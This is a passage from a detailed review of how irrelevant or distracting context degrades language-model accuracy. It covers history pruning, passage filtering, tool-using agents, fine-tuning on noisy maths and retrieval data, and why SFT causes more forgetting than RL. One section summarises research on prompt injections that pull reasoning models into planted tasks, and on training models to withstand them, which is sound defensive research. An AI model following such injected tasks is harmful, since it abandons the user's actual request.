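The rewriting prompt in GSM-Noise had the model clean up the problem and solve it in the same reply. The original text therefore stayed in the input, which may be one reason the average gain was so small. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe a variant that keeps the original text next to the rewritten version, in case the rewrite dropped something important. They acknowledge that the irrelevant text could then still affect the answer.

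#### Pruning the history

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* shows how much an unedited history can hurt performance. Suzgun and colleagues gave two models the 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, one after another. In one condition, the input also included all earlier problems from the same exam with the model's answers. In another, the instructions were the same but the memory was empty. The table converts the paper's percentages into the number of problems solved.

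| Added to the new problem | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, out of 60 | GPT-4o, out of 60 | Both, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 14 | 32 (27%) |
| All earlier problems and answers | 10 | 5 | 15 (13%) |
| Only the most similar ones | 20 | 11 | 31 (26%) |
| Notes kept by the model | 26 | 16 | 42 (35%) |

Including the full history cut the number of solved problems by more than half. Starting each problem with a fresh input, the simplest form of isolation, avoided that loss entirely. Including only the most similar problems worked about as well. The notes did better, but that gain comes from useful strategies the model had saved, not from the absence of noise.

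The history is an imperfect example of noise because it may have contained useful methods along with many wrong solutions. The numbers are also small, and one is uncertain because GPT-4o's score on the 2024 exam with the full history is 6.7% in the paper's text but 13.3% in its table. The count above uses the table, and the lower figure would make the loss slightly larger.

Pruning doesn't always help this much. Removing a model's earlier replies from ordinary conversations brought only a very small average gain. Follow-up questions may depend on earlier replies, unlike AIME problems, which are independent of each other. Isolation is therefore a good remedy for the old chats in NoisyBench, where the new question is unrelated to the conversation, but software must detect that the question is unrelated before it can safely start a new context.

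#### Filtering passages

In RAG, a filter can score the retrieved passages and discard the weak ones. A filter that scores passages by similarity to the question easily removes random documents but tends to keep hard negatives, because they resemble the question. Like better search, it can improve accuracy while leaving in the most harmful passages.

*ReFilter* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole passages. It combines the selected evidence with the model's internal vectors, so the passages don't lengthen the input. The paper reports that the method stays accurate when search results are noisy, both on the kinds of material it was built for and on others. Unlike rewriting, the method needs access to the model's internals, so developers can't add it to a model they can use only through an API.

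### Why a filter can fail

Lee and colleagues give two reasons why context engineering did not help. The language models that do the engineering are vulnerable to noise, so they remove only part of it. They also sometimes discard information that the task needs. The paper does not report how often either problem occurred. Both reasons fit the three tested methods only loosely, because those methods edit notes and instructions, not the documents. However, the curator in Dynamic Cheatsheet reads each noisy question and could copy irrelevant material from a distractor into the notes for the next question.

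Both reasons apply more directly to real filters. A language model has to process a passage to decide whether it matters, and every mechanism that lets a distractor affect an answer can also let it affect this decision. Filtering with a different model may not help much, because passages that distract one model tend to distract others. Still, deciding which passages are relevant may be easier than solving the problem while ignoring the irrelevant ones. The gains from rewriting show that a model can sometimes remove a distractor that would have misled it.

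Losing needed facts does more harm when a question needs more of them. Suppose each question needs four passages, and the model answers 50% of questions correctly when it gets all four along with distractors. A filter that removes only the distractors raises accuracy to 70%, but the model always fails if the filter drops any of the four passages.

A filter that keeps each needed passage with a probability of 0.95 sounds reliable. But if its mistakes are independent, all four passages survive only $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of the time. Accuracy after filtering is then

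$$0.95^4 \times 70\% \approx 57\%,$$

a gain of 7 points instead of 20. With a probability of 0.85 per passage, all four survive only 52% of the time, and accuracy falls to about 37%. The filter now does more harm than the distractors did.

More generally, if accuracy is $a$ without the filter and $b$ with a perfect one, and a question needs $k$ passages, the filter helps only if it keeps each needed passage with a probability above

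$$r = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/k}.$$

With the same accuracies of 50% and 70%, the filter breaks even at these values:

| Passages the question needs | Probability of keeping each one at which the filter breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 8 | 96% |

The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose the filter misses some distractors, so that accuracy rises only to 60% when all the evidence survives. With the filter that keeps each needed passage 95% of the time, accuracy would then be $0.95^4 \times 60\%$, or about 49%, slightly lower than with no filter. A developer could make the filter delete more text to catch the remaining distractors, but it would then probably delete more of the needed passages too.

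The example is pessimistic in two ways. First, a model that loses one passage may still know or guess the missing fact. If it answered 20% of such questions correctly, accuracy with the 0.85 filter would be about 46% instead of 37%. Second, the filter's mistakes may cluster. In the extreme case, it would keep all four passages for 85% of questions and lose all four for the rest, and accuracy would be nearly 60%. Developers therefore need to measure how often the filter keeps all the evidence a question requires, which can't be calculated from the average for single passages alone.

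The risk also depends on the task. Most NoisyBench questions outside the document tests need no added document, so a filter could delete everything before the question and lose nothing. Musique and MultihopRAG are closer to the example because they need facts from several passages. An average over all eleven tests could hide this difference between tasks.

### Agents with tools

An agent could in principle filter its own inputs by searching for what it needs and ignoring the rest. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving reasoning models tools such as a document retriever and a calculator. The agents consistently scored higher than the same models without tools on clean inputs, but lower when the inputs included random documents, old chats or hard negatives.

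Because this comparison includes clean scores, it shows that the tools made the models less robust. They raised accuracy on clean inputs and lowered it on noisy ones. A developer who tested only on clean inputs would have chosen the agent and got worse results on noisy inputs.

The paper proposes three causes. Agents tend to trust tool outputs and whatever else is in the context, so they treat distractors as reliable evidence. They also work in several steps, and an idea taken from a distractor in one step can return as an assumption in later ones. Finally, noise can affect which tool an agent chooses, so that it keeps searching for the wrong thing and fills its input with more irrelevant text.

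The second cause could matter a lot in long tasks. If a distractor has a 5% chance of misleading an agent at each step, and the agent never drops a wrong idea, about 40% of runs will contain a wrong idea after ten steps ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). An agent that checks its work would do better.

All three causes are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them. The agents had both tools that add new text to the input, such as the retriever, and a calculator, which returns only a number. Comparing agents that had only one of these kinds of tool would show whether the extra text causes the loss. Running the same planning steps without any tools would show how much of the loss comes from planning.

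The kind of feedback an agent gets may also matter. In AppWorld, failing code produces an error, which gives the agent a reason to revise its plan, and ACE's notes improved scores there even without the correct answers. An irrelevant document produces no error, so an agent that bases its plan on one may have no sign that anything is wrong.

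## When has fine-tuning on noisy examples worked?

Fine-tuning on noisy examples is meant to make the model itself harder to distract, which prompting and filtering don't do. Lee and colleagues found that SFT on such examples lowered most of the scores they measured, but several other groups report large gains on noisy inputs. The clearest evidence comes from artificial maths problems, where researchers can count the distractors and compare accuracy on clean and noisy problems after training.

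### Maths problems built from graphs

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test called GSM-DC. A program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It picks a path that leads to the quantity in the question, then adds distractor nodes off that path. Finally, it turns each node into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

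In one problem, each Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, each Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the task is to find how many Zion Markets a Science Park has. The answer is 4. A noisy version adds distractors such as "The number of each Arts Campus's La Michoacana Meat Market equals 4." The answer never depends on distractors, but they are hard negatives because they look just like the useful sentences.

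The main score, step accuracy, counts a solution as correct only if every equation in it is right and uses quantities that the model has already worked out.

The researchers first tested six models without training them, using five worked examples in the prompt. On problems that need five steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Yang and colleagues report that the error rate $E$ grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors $m$:

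$$E \propto m^{\delta}.$$

For Grok-3-Beta, the reported $\delta$ is about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors would then raise the error rate by 8% on two-step problems and 40% on five-step problems.

The second exponent doesn't fit the scores above. Going from one distractor to fifteen should multiply the error rate by $15^{0.49}$, or about 3.8, but the actual rate rose only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The researchers may have fitted the curve to a different measure. An error rate also can't exceed 100%, so a power law can hold only over a limited range. The safer conclusion is that accuracy falls steadily as distractors are added.

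#### Training with and without distractors

Yang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems that need 2 to 15 steps. They made several versions of the training set with different numbers of distractors. For a two-step problem, the light version has up to two distractors, the medium version three or four, and the hard version at least five. The table shows step accuracy on new problems of the same lengths and on longer ones that need 16 to 22 steps.

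| Training problems | Clean | Noisy | Drop | Longer, clean | Longer, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0% | 35.9% | 46.0 points | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Light noise | 67.3% | 64.8% | 2.5 points | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Medium noise | 69.4% | 65.8% | 3.6 points | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Hard noise | 82.3% | 78.0% | 4.3 points | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixed noise | 78.1% | 73.2% | 4.9 points | 15.6% | 15.3% |

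The model trained on clean problems and the model trained on hard noise do equally well on clean problems, but distractors lower the first model's score by 46 points and the second's by only 4. Maths practice can't explain this difference, because both models had the same amount. GSM-Noise didn't include this comparison, so its gains were much harder to interpret.

The 46-point drop probably exaggerates how distractible the model was before fine-tuning. Every sentence in a clean GSM-DC problem is needed to solve it, so a model trained on 50 passes through such problems can learn to use every number it reads. Part of the benefit of noisy training may be that it avoids teaching this habit. The table omits the model before fine-tuning, whose results would show how large that part is.

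It is also odd that fine-tuning on light noise lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, since "light" problems of eleven steps or more contain no distractors. The reason isn't clear, but accuracy may vary a lot between training runs, which would make the ranking of light, medium and hard noise less certain than it looks. The difference between 46 points and 4 is probably too large for such variation to explain.

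The model trained on light noise also resisted larger amounts of the same noise. It scored 60.6% on problems with hard noise, about 7 points below its clean score.

The benefit of training on noise carried over less well to longer problems. In Yang and colleagues' results for mixed noise, the model trained on noise scored 33.3% on 16-step problems, and the model trained on clean problems scored 22.0%. On problems with 17 to 22 steps, their averages were almost the same, at 12.4% and 11.7%. These problems, which the researchers call "out-of-distribution", are new only in their length, and their distractors are of the same kind as in training.

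A search procedure helped more on the longer problems. A second model scored each step of several possible solutions, and the model trained on hard noise continued only from the highest-scoring ones. This raised its accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% on longer noisy problems and from 78.0% to 79.5% on noisy problems of familiar length.

#### Updating all the weights or only a few

The results in the table come from updating every weight in the model. Yang and colleagues call this "continued pretraining", but it is SFT on problems paired with solutions. They compared it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a matrix of weights $W$, LoRA uses

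$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many.

Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by much more when the training problems were clean than when they contained distractors, but it still did better on both familiar and longer problems. The paper lists a single learning rate for both methods, though, and LoRA usually needs a higher one, so tuning LoRA's rate might have narrowed the gap.

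In Yang and colleagues' table, the model fully fine-tuned on problems without distractors lost more than half its accuracy on noisy problems. This contradicts their further conclusion that even this training makes the model robust.

### Fine-tuning for noisy search results

Most work on training against noise concerns RAG. In 2023, Yoran and colleagues introduced RetRobust, which trains a model on a mixture of high-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. A method called RAAT followed in 2024. It gives the model several versions of each question with different passages, and computes the loss, a measure of error, for each. It then trains on

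$$L_{\max} + w\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2,$$

where $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the losses on the worst and best versions and $w$ sets the strength of the second term. The model is therefore penalised both for its worst result and for the gap between worst and best.

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models still need such schemes. They fine-tuned older and newer chat models on four sets of factual questions, and varied the passage paired with each training question. At test time, the models got the top five passages from a Wikipedia search. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, averaged over the four sets. IRM, another elaborate scheme, penalises a model if its loss varies a lot between kinds of passage.

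| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 | 33.0 |
| Passage with the answer, if found | 39.3 | 46.0 | 40.8 |
| Top-ranked passage | 41.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 |
| Randomly chosen retrieved passage | 41.1 | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| Passage retrieved for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 | 39.7 |
| RetRobust | 40.7 | 47.8 | 41.3 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 | not reported |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 | 40.6 |

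On Llama 3, picking a retrieved passage at random worked better than any of the three elaborate schemes. Such a passage differs from a random distractor because the search system found it for the same question, so it may contain the answer or be a hard negative.

Ding and colleagues conclude that elaborate training brings less benefit as models improve. For the two Llama models, this conclusion depends mostly on IRM, which was the best method by 5 points on Llama 2 but beat neither of the two simplest methods on Llama 3. The other methods in the table differ more from each other on Llama 3 than on Llama 2. The evidence that simple training is good enough is stronger than the evidence for this trend.

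Training with randomly chosen passages still helped, raising Llama 3's score by 13.5 points and Qwen2.5's by almost 8. The study therefore supports plain SFT over more elaborate versions.

It is less clear that the models learned to resist noise. Training with passages retrieved for other questions raised Llama 3's score by 11 points, about as much as training with passages that contained the answer. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from learning what form of answer the test requires. Exact matching marks a full sentence wrong when the expected answer is a single name, which is probably why Llama 2 scored only 2.2% without fine-tuning.

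Another experiment points the same way. The researchers trained Llama 3 on one question set, HotpotQA, and tested it on the other three. With randomly chosen passages, its gain on Natural Questions was 4.1 points, compared with 13.3 when it trained on that set. On WebQuestions, the gain shrank from 26.3 points to 1.7. Resistance to irrelevant passages should help on any question set, whereas habits of wording can differ from one set to the next. (On TriviaQA, both gains were small.)

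#### Does the drop get smaller?

Ding and colleagues always tested with retrieved passages, so they have no clean scores. In *CL-RAG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring robustness. They tested each model twice, first with the top five passages and then after randomly replacing one of them with a passage retrieved for another question.

They trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on 6,000 questions. Their own method has three stages. The model first gets at least two passages that contain the answer, then ordinary search results, then search results in which one passage is irrelevant or falsified. These are the average percentages of exact matches on four question sets:

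| Training | Five retrieved passages | One replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 44.1 | 1.8 points |
| RAAT | 41.0 | 39.2 | 1.9 points |
| Ordinary search results | 55.7 | 53.5 | 2.2 points |
| RetRobust | 55.9 | 53.9 | 2.1 points |
| Three stages | 58.1 | 56.2 | 1.9 points |

Training in three stages raised the models' accuracy at answering from search results by 12 points, but it didn't make them less sensitive to the extra noise. Adding an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 2 points both before and after training.

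The test could easily miss an improvement, though. The replaced passage may have contained the answer, and no training on noisy examples can make up for that loss if the model hasn't already learned the answer. The other retrieved passages also include distractors, so the first column doesn't measure accuracy on clean input. Better resistance to those distractors would raise both columns equally.

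RAAT made the model perform worse than it did without training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RAAT's training data, which always included a passage with the answer, whereas real search results often lack one. Ding and colleagues found that RAAT helped Llama 3, but less than simpler training did.

### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues used their measure of distracting effect to choose training passages. Before training, they found that adding one highly distracting passage to the relevant one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points in seven models. They then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results, and another used results that a second model had re-sorted. In the third, "hard" set, half the questions came with one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones, and the other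 half came with five distracting passages.

These results are for Llama 3.1 8B on new questions from Natural Questions, the dataset the training questions came from. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected words, so longer answers aren't penalised.

| Training passages | Relevant passage present | No relevant passage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
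| Ordinary search results | 62.4% | 21.0% | 46.9% |
| Re-sorted results | 63.2% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| Hard | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

Hard training helped most when the input contained no relevant passage and the model had to ignore the input and answer from memory. When there was a relevant passage, the model trained this way did slightly worse than the models trained on search results. Some of the gain without a relevant passage may come from guessing more often, if the untrained model often declined to answer.

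Hard training also raised accuracy on questions from other sources, from 73.5% to 82.0% on TriviaQA and from 40.6% to 51.0% on WebQuestions. On PopQA, training on re-sorted results did slightly better than hard training. Amiraz and colleagues also report that answers without a relevant passage improved for all three types of test passage. Training on the hardest distractors therefore also helped with ordinary search results, although the two overlap because many of the hardest distractors came from search.

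### Learning how far to trust the input

The trade-off in that table suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model how much to rely on its input. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) studied this in *Information Abundance Paradox* by using LoRA to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every question came with eight documents, and none, four or all of them were from the same field as the question, so only the documents' relevance changed.

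At test time, the models got documents that supported the right answer, documents that supported a wrong one, or no documents. Training with more relevant documents improved accuracy with supporting documents, but it lowered accuracy without documents and made the models easier to mislead.

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that when the training input contains useful information, a model can reduce its errors by reading that information instead of storing it in its weights. They support this with a proof about the least information the weights must hold to keep errors below a given level. A longer input can only lower this minimum or leave it unchanged, because a model can always ignore the extra text. The proof shows only that a model could store less, and the evidence that training makes it do so comes from the experiments.

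In this study, training on one kind of unhelpful text helped models resist another. The models trained with eight documents from other fields, in effect random distractors, resisted false evidence better than those trained on relevant documents. They also did better with no documents at all, but they made less use of documents that could have helped. The study didn't test the models on irrelevant documents, so it doesn't show how well they resist ordinary noise.

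### Reasoning models that learned to stay on task

The studies so far trained models that answer briefly or follow simple worked solutions. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained four small reasoning models to withstand prompt injections meant to draw them into a different task. The training method is also relevant to noise, although these attacks are not strictly noise.

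For SFT, the researchers used 5,100 prompts with planted tasks. Stronger reasoning models wrote the target responses, and the researchers kept those that were correct and not distracted by the planted tasks. They also tried preference training with DPO, using 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses, and SFT followed by DPO. The table averages the paper's separate scores on five tests (general knowledge, maths, following instructions, using tools and judging answers).

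| Model | Untrained, clean | Untrained, distracted | DPO | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 58.7 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.4 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.0 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Phi-4 mini | 59.6 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

SFT recovered roughly half or more of the lost accuracy in three of the models, but only about a tenth in DeepSeek. Adding DPO afterwards helped a little. DeepSeek gained more from DPO than the other models did, almost entirely because its instruction-following score rose from 18.5 to 56.6. The other models gained 2 points or less on that test, so the figure may be an error.

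DPO alone had no effect, but Huang and colleagues got large gains from it on their multiple-choice questions. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because SFT had more than three times as many examples. The result therefore doesn't show that preference training can't work.

The planted tasks in training and testing came from the same categories, such as logic puzzles and contest mathematics, so the models may have learned to recognise those kinds of task rather than irrelevant text in general. The comparison also doesn't include scores on clean inputs after training, so it doesn't show whether training made the models worse on them.

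### What the successes have in common

The inputs were short in most of these studies. Yang and colleagues removed training problems longer than 2,048 tokens, and Ding and colleagues tested with five passages of 100 words each. Neither group tried its method on inputs as long as most of those in NoisyBench, and finding the useful text in such long inputs may be a different problem.

Most of the training also concentrated on one type of task. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as that of Lee and colleagues and made 50 passes through the data instead of one, yet their model did very well on noisy problems. So a high learning rate and long training don't necessarily ruin a model's performance on the task it is trained on. But Yang and colleagues tested only that task, so they would have missed any damage to other abilities. NoisyBench is far more likely to reveal such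 damage because it covers a wider range of tasks.

The test noise usually resembled the training noise too. GSM-DC used the same sentence patterns for both, and the RAG studies used the same search system. Models trained with few distractors also did well with many, and models trained on very distracting passages did well on ordinary search results. These changes are modest compared with, for example, going from retrieved passages to old chats.

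The type of model seems to matter less than the contrast between Lee and colleagues' results and those of GSM-Noise suggested. Most successes involved models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, yet Zhang, Xu and colleagues substantially improved three reasoning models with SFT. Two of them were Qwen3 models, similar to those that SFT damaged in NoisyBench. The target answers may explain part of the difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used responses from other reasoning models, which are probably similar to what a reasoning model already writes.

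## Why can fine-tuning make a model worse, and does reinforcement learning avoid this?

SFT trains a model to reproduce the words of a target answer, including words that have little to do with getting the answer right. If the target answer differs a lot from what the model would have written, learning it can damage abilities the model already had. Lee and colleagues attribute their fine-tuned models' low scores to this damage, and report that RL avoids it.

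### What the SFT loss measures

For an input $x$ and a target answer made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the SFT loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each target token, given the input and the preceding target tokens. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

A target token adds 0.7 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gives it 0.01. A few surprising tokens can therefore dominate training. In a 100-token answer where the model gives ten tokens a probability of 0.01 and the other ninety 0.9, the ten account for 83% of the loss.

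A token can be surprising without making the answer better. For the baker problem, a model might normally begin "First, find how many rolls the baker made", while the target begins "6 × 8 = 48". Both lead to 18, but the loss is high because the model would have started differently. To raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, training has to multiply its odds by 99. Targets written in an unfamiliar style require many such changes, even when the model could already solve the problem.

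### Forgetting, and learning from one's own answers

A model uses the same weights for all its tasks, so changing them to help it imitate one kind of answer can disrupt its other tasks. Catastrophic forgetting can occur this way.

How much a model forgets seems to depend on who wrote the answers it learns from. In RL, a model's policy is its rule for choosing what to write. Training is on-policy if the model learns from answers its current version wrote, and off-policy if they come from people, other models or an older version of the same model.

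Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the gain in accuracy on that task and the average drop on the others, along with a maths test and two safety tests. They compared three kinds of training:

- SFT on correct answers from a larger Llama model
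- SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written before training
- RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

RL improved the models at the trained task without a noticeable drop on other tasks. SFT on the larger model's answers sometimes produced a bigger gain than RL, for example in instruction following, but it caused more forgetting than SFT on the trained model's own answers.

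Even SFT on the model's own answers caused more forgetting than RL did for a similar gain. The model should have been likely to give those answers at first, but it changes during training while the stored answers stay the same, so it is soon training on answers from an older version of itself. When Chen and colleagues had the model write fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused much less forgetting.

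#### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's answers from what it used to write. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training and $q(y)$ its probability afterwards, one version of the divergence is

$$KL(q \parallel p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

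Suppose that a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Two trained models might both be right every time and still be at very different distances from the original:

| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Stops writing C | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Writes only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

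RL with a right-or-wrong reward tends towards the second row, because it strengthens right answers that the model already writes. SFT leads to the third row if all the targets are B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL ends at whichever always-right model has the smallest divergence from the original.

They tested the idea by training Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and RL. RL improved the model's accuracy on the new task while hardly changing its accuracy on six unrelated tests. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing accuracy on the unrelated tests, and the loss was sharpest when the new task was maths.

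In these experiments, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a much simpler image-recognition task, where the researchers could train small networks until they stopped improving, it accounted for 96%. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

The proof uses $KL(q \parallel p)$, but the best predictor in the measurements was $KL(p \parallel q)$. The difference is probably minor, since the divergence used in the proof accounted for 93% of the variation in the image task. More importantly, Shenfeld and colleagues can't yet explain why a large shift on one task damages performance on others.

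#### Fresh answers or wrong answers?

In RL, unlike in SFT, the model writes the answers it trains on, and training makes wrong answers less probable as well as making right ones more probable. Either difference could explain why RL causes less forgetting, and some researchers had argued for the second.

To separate them, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions:

| | Learns only from right answers | Learns from right and wrong answers |
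|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | Simplified RL | GRPO, a common RL method |
| Answers written in advance by others | SFT | SimPO, a form of preference training |

The two methods in the top row caused less forgetting than the two in the bottom row. Training on wrong answers made little difference. The simplified RL method amounts to SFT on correct answers that the model generates anew at every step, so the SFT loss itself doesn't seem to cause the forgetting.

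#### A theoretical puzzle

The mathematics of the two methods might suggest the opposite result. SFT minimises the divergence of the model from the target answers, which heavily penalises the model for giving a very low probability to anything in the targets. RL minimises a divergence in the other direction, from the model to an ideal policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the first divergence is calculated on samples from the targets and the second on samples from the model. Researchers often expect minimising the first to preserve a wider range of behaviour.

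Chen and colleagues examined this with a simulation in which bell curves represent an old ability and a new one. When the model had only one curve, learning the new task meant moving it away from the old ability, and RL lost slightly more of that ability than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). When the model had a separate curve for each ability, SFT lost 0.12 of the old one, while RL moved the new curve and left the old one largely intact. The second version is probably closer to reality because a language model has many abilities, but a simulation this simple can only suggest why RL preserves more.

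### Did forgetting cause the SFT losses in NoisyBench?

The way Lee and colleagues used SFT could have caused forgetting, because the target answers came from Nvidia's collection rather than from the models being trained. Both Qwen3 models got worse on all eleven tests. But without the fine-tuned models' scores on clean inputs, forgetting remains a guess, and several other causes would also produce a broad decline.

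The targets may have lacked full reasoning, since the paper's description of them doesn't mention a chain of thought. Reasoning models that learn to answer immediately would probably do worse on every hard test. But the one output printed from a fine-tuned model still contains a chain of thought, and the DeepSeek model's AIME score with hard negatives rose from 26.7 to 40.0 after SFT. A model that had stopped reasoning would be unlikely to improve on contest mathematics. The Qwen3 models may still have learned to reason less, and comparing their output lengths before and after training would show whether they did.

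The 8,192-token limit on training examples may also have removed the question, part of the answer or both from long examples. The model would have learned to answer a question it could not see, or to stop halfway. The RL runs had an even shorter input limit and did no similar damage, but a missing question matters less in RL. The model's attempts would probably all fail and get the same reward, and this RL method learns nothing when all rewards are equal, whereas SFT would still train the model to produce the target answer. Lee and colleagues do not report how many examples exceeded the limit.

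The training settings are another possible cause. The SFT learning rate was $10^{-5}$, ten times the RL rate. This was not obviously too high, because Chen and colleagues used the same rate as a milder alternative to their usual $10^{-4}$. The lower rate caused less forgetting in their experiments, but the models also learned less, even with more passes through the data.

However, the total change also depends on the number of updates. With eight examples per update, training could have taken anywhere from about 560 to more than 560,000 updates, depending on the version of NoisyInstruct. The paper also reports only one set of SFT settings, so milder training might have worked better.

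Zhang, Xu and colleagues improved two similar Qwen3 models with SFT on different targets, but their data, task and settings also differed. A cleaner test would train two copies of one Qwen3 model on the same noisy questions, one with Nvidia's answers and the other with correct answers that the model had just written. If only the copy trained on Nvidia's answers got worse, unfamiliar targets would be the likely cause.

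### Memorising the training task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues studied a different weakness. They trained models on one version of a task and tested them on another, with changed rules or different-looking images. For example, a king in a card game might count as 10 during training and 13 in the test. RL with an outcome reward helped the models handle the new versions, whereas SFT seemed to make them memorise the training rules.

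Lee and colleagues cite this work in connection with catastrophic forgetting, but forgetting means losing an old ability, and the failures here were on new versions of a task. The work may be more relevant to robustness, because a model could memorise what the training distractors look like and then fail on a different kind. Chu and colleagues changed rules and images rather than adding distractors, so their results make this plausible but don't test it.

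They also found that SFT was useful before RL, because it made the models' output format stable enough for RL to work. RL can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes writes. If the model never produces a correct answer in a form that the scoring software accepts, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. SFT can supply answers that the model would not have found.

#### The case for SFT

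Better targets may remove much of SFT's disadvantage. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to what the original network would have chosen. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, but nobody could calculate such labels for a large language model. In a more practical test, they ran SFT on answers from an RL-trained model, and it matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. A developer would still need to run RL once to get those answers.

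*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause in the training data, but for models that process images and text. It proposes filtering the data to help SFT generalise better, and points out that small models trained with SFT on a stronger model's answers sometimes reason better than models trained with RL. The DeepSeek 8B model in NoisyBench was trained this way, by fine-tuning a Llama model on answers from the full DeepSeek R1.

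These results are a reason to choose SFT targets carefully rather than abandon SFT. They also make the NoisyBench result harder to generalise, because it comes from a single set of targets.

### How GRPO uses a reward

Lee and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the same RL method as in the forgetting studies. The model writes several answers to a question, and a scoring rule gives each answer a reward $r_i$. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages:

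$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes three answers to the baker problem. The first uses the right numbers and gets 18. The second adds the 12 years from the distractor, subtracts them later and also gets 18. The third gets 30. With an outcome reward, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.67 and their standard deviation is 0.47, so the advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The second answer gets as much reinforcement as the first. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all its tokens, so training also makes the second answer's irrelevant steps more probable.

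Now suppose that the scoring rule gives an extra point for identifying the useful information, and only the first answer earns it:

| Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with extra point | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the useful information identified | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Right, after distracted reasoning | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.22 |

Training now strengthens the sound answer but not the distracted one. Lee and colleagues base their rationale-aware reward (RARE) on this idea. They asked the model to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked section of its output. A second language model, the judge, compared that section with a correct reference and gave a reward if they matched. The model being trained also got rewards, omitted from the table, for a correct final answer and a valid format.

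GRPO also limits how far each update can go. If $\rho$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, for example, there is nothing more to gain from a token in a good answer once it has become 20% more probable. Lee and colleagues also included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Such penalties don't seem to be the main reason why RL causes little forgetting. In most of their comparisons, Chen and colleagues got similar results without one.

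#### Why an outcome reward can still help

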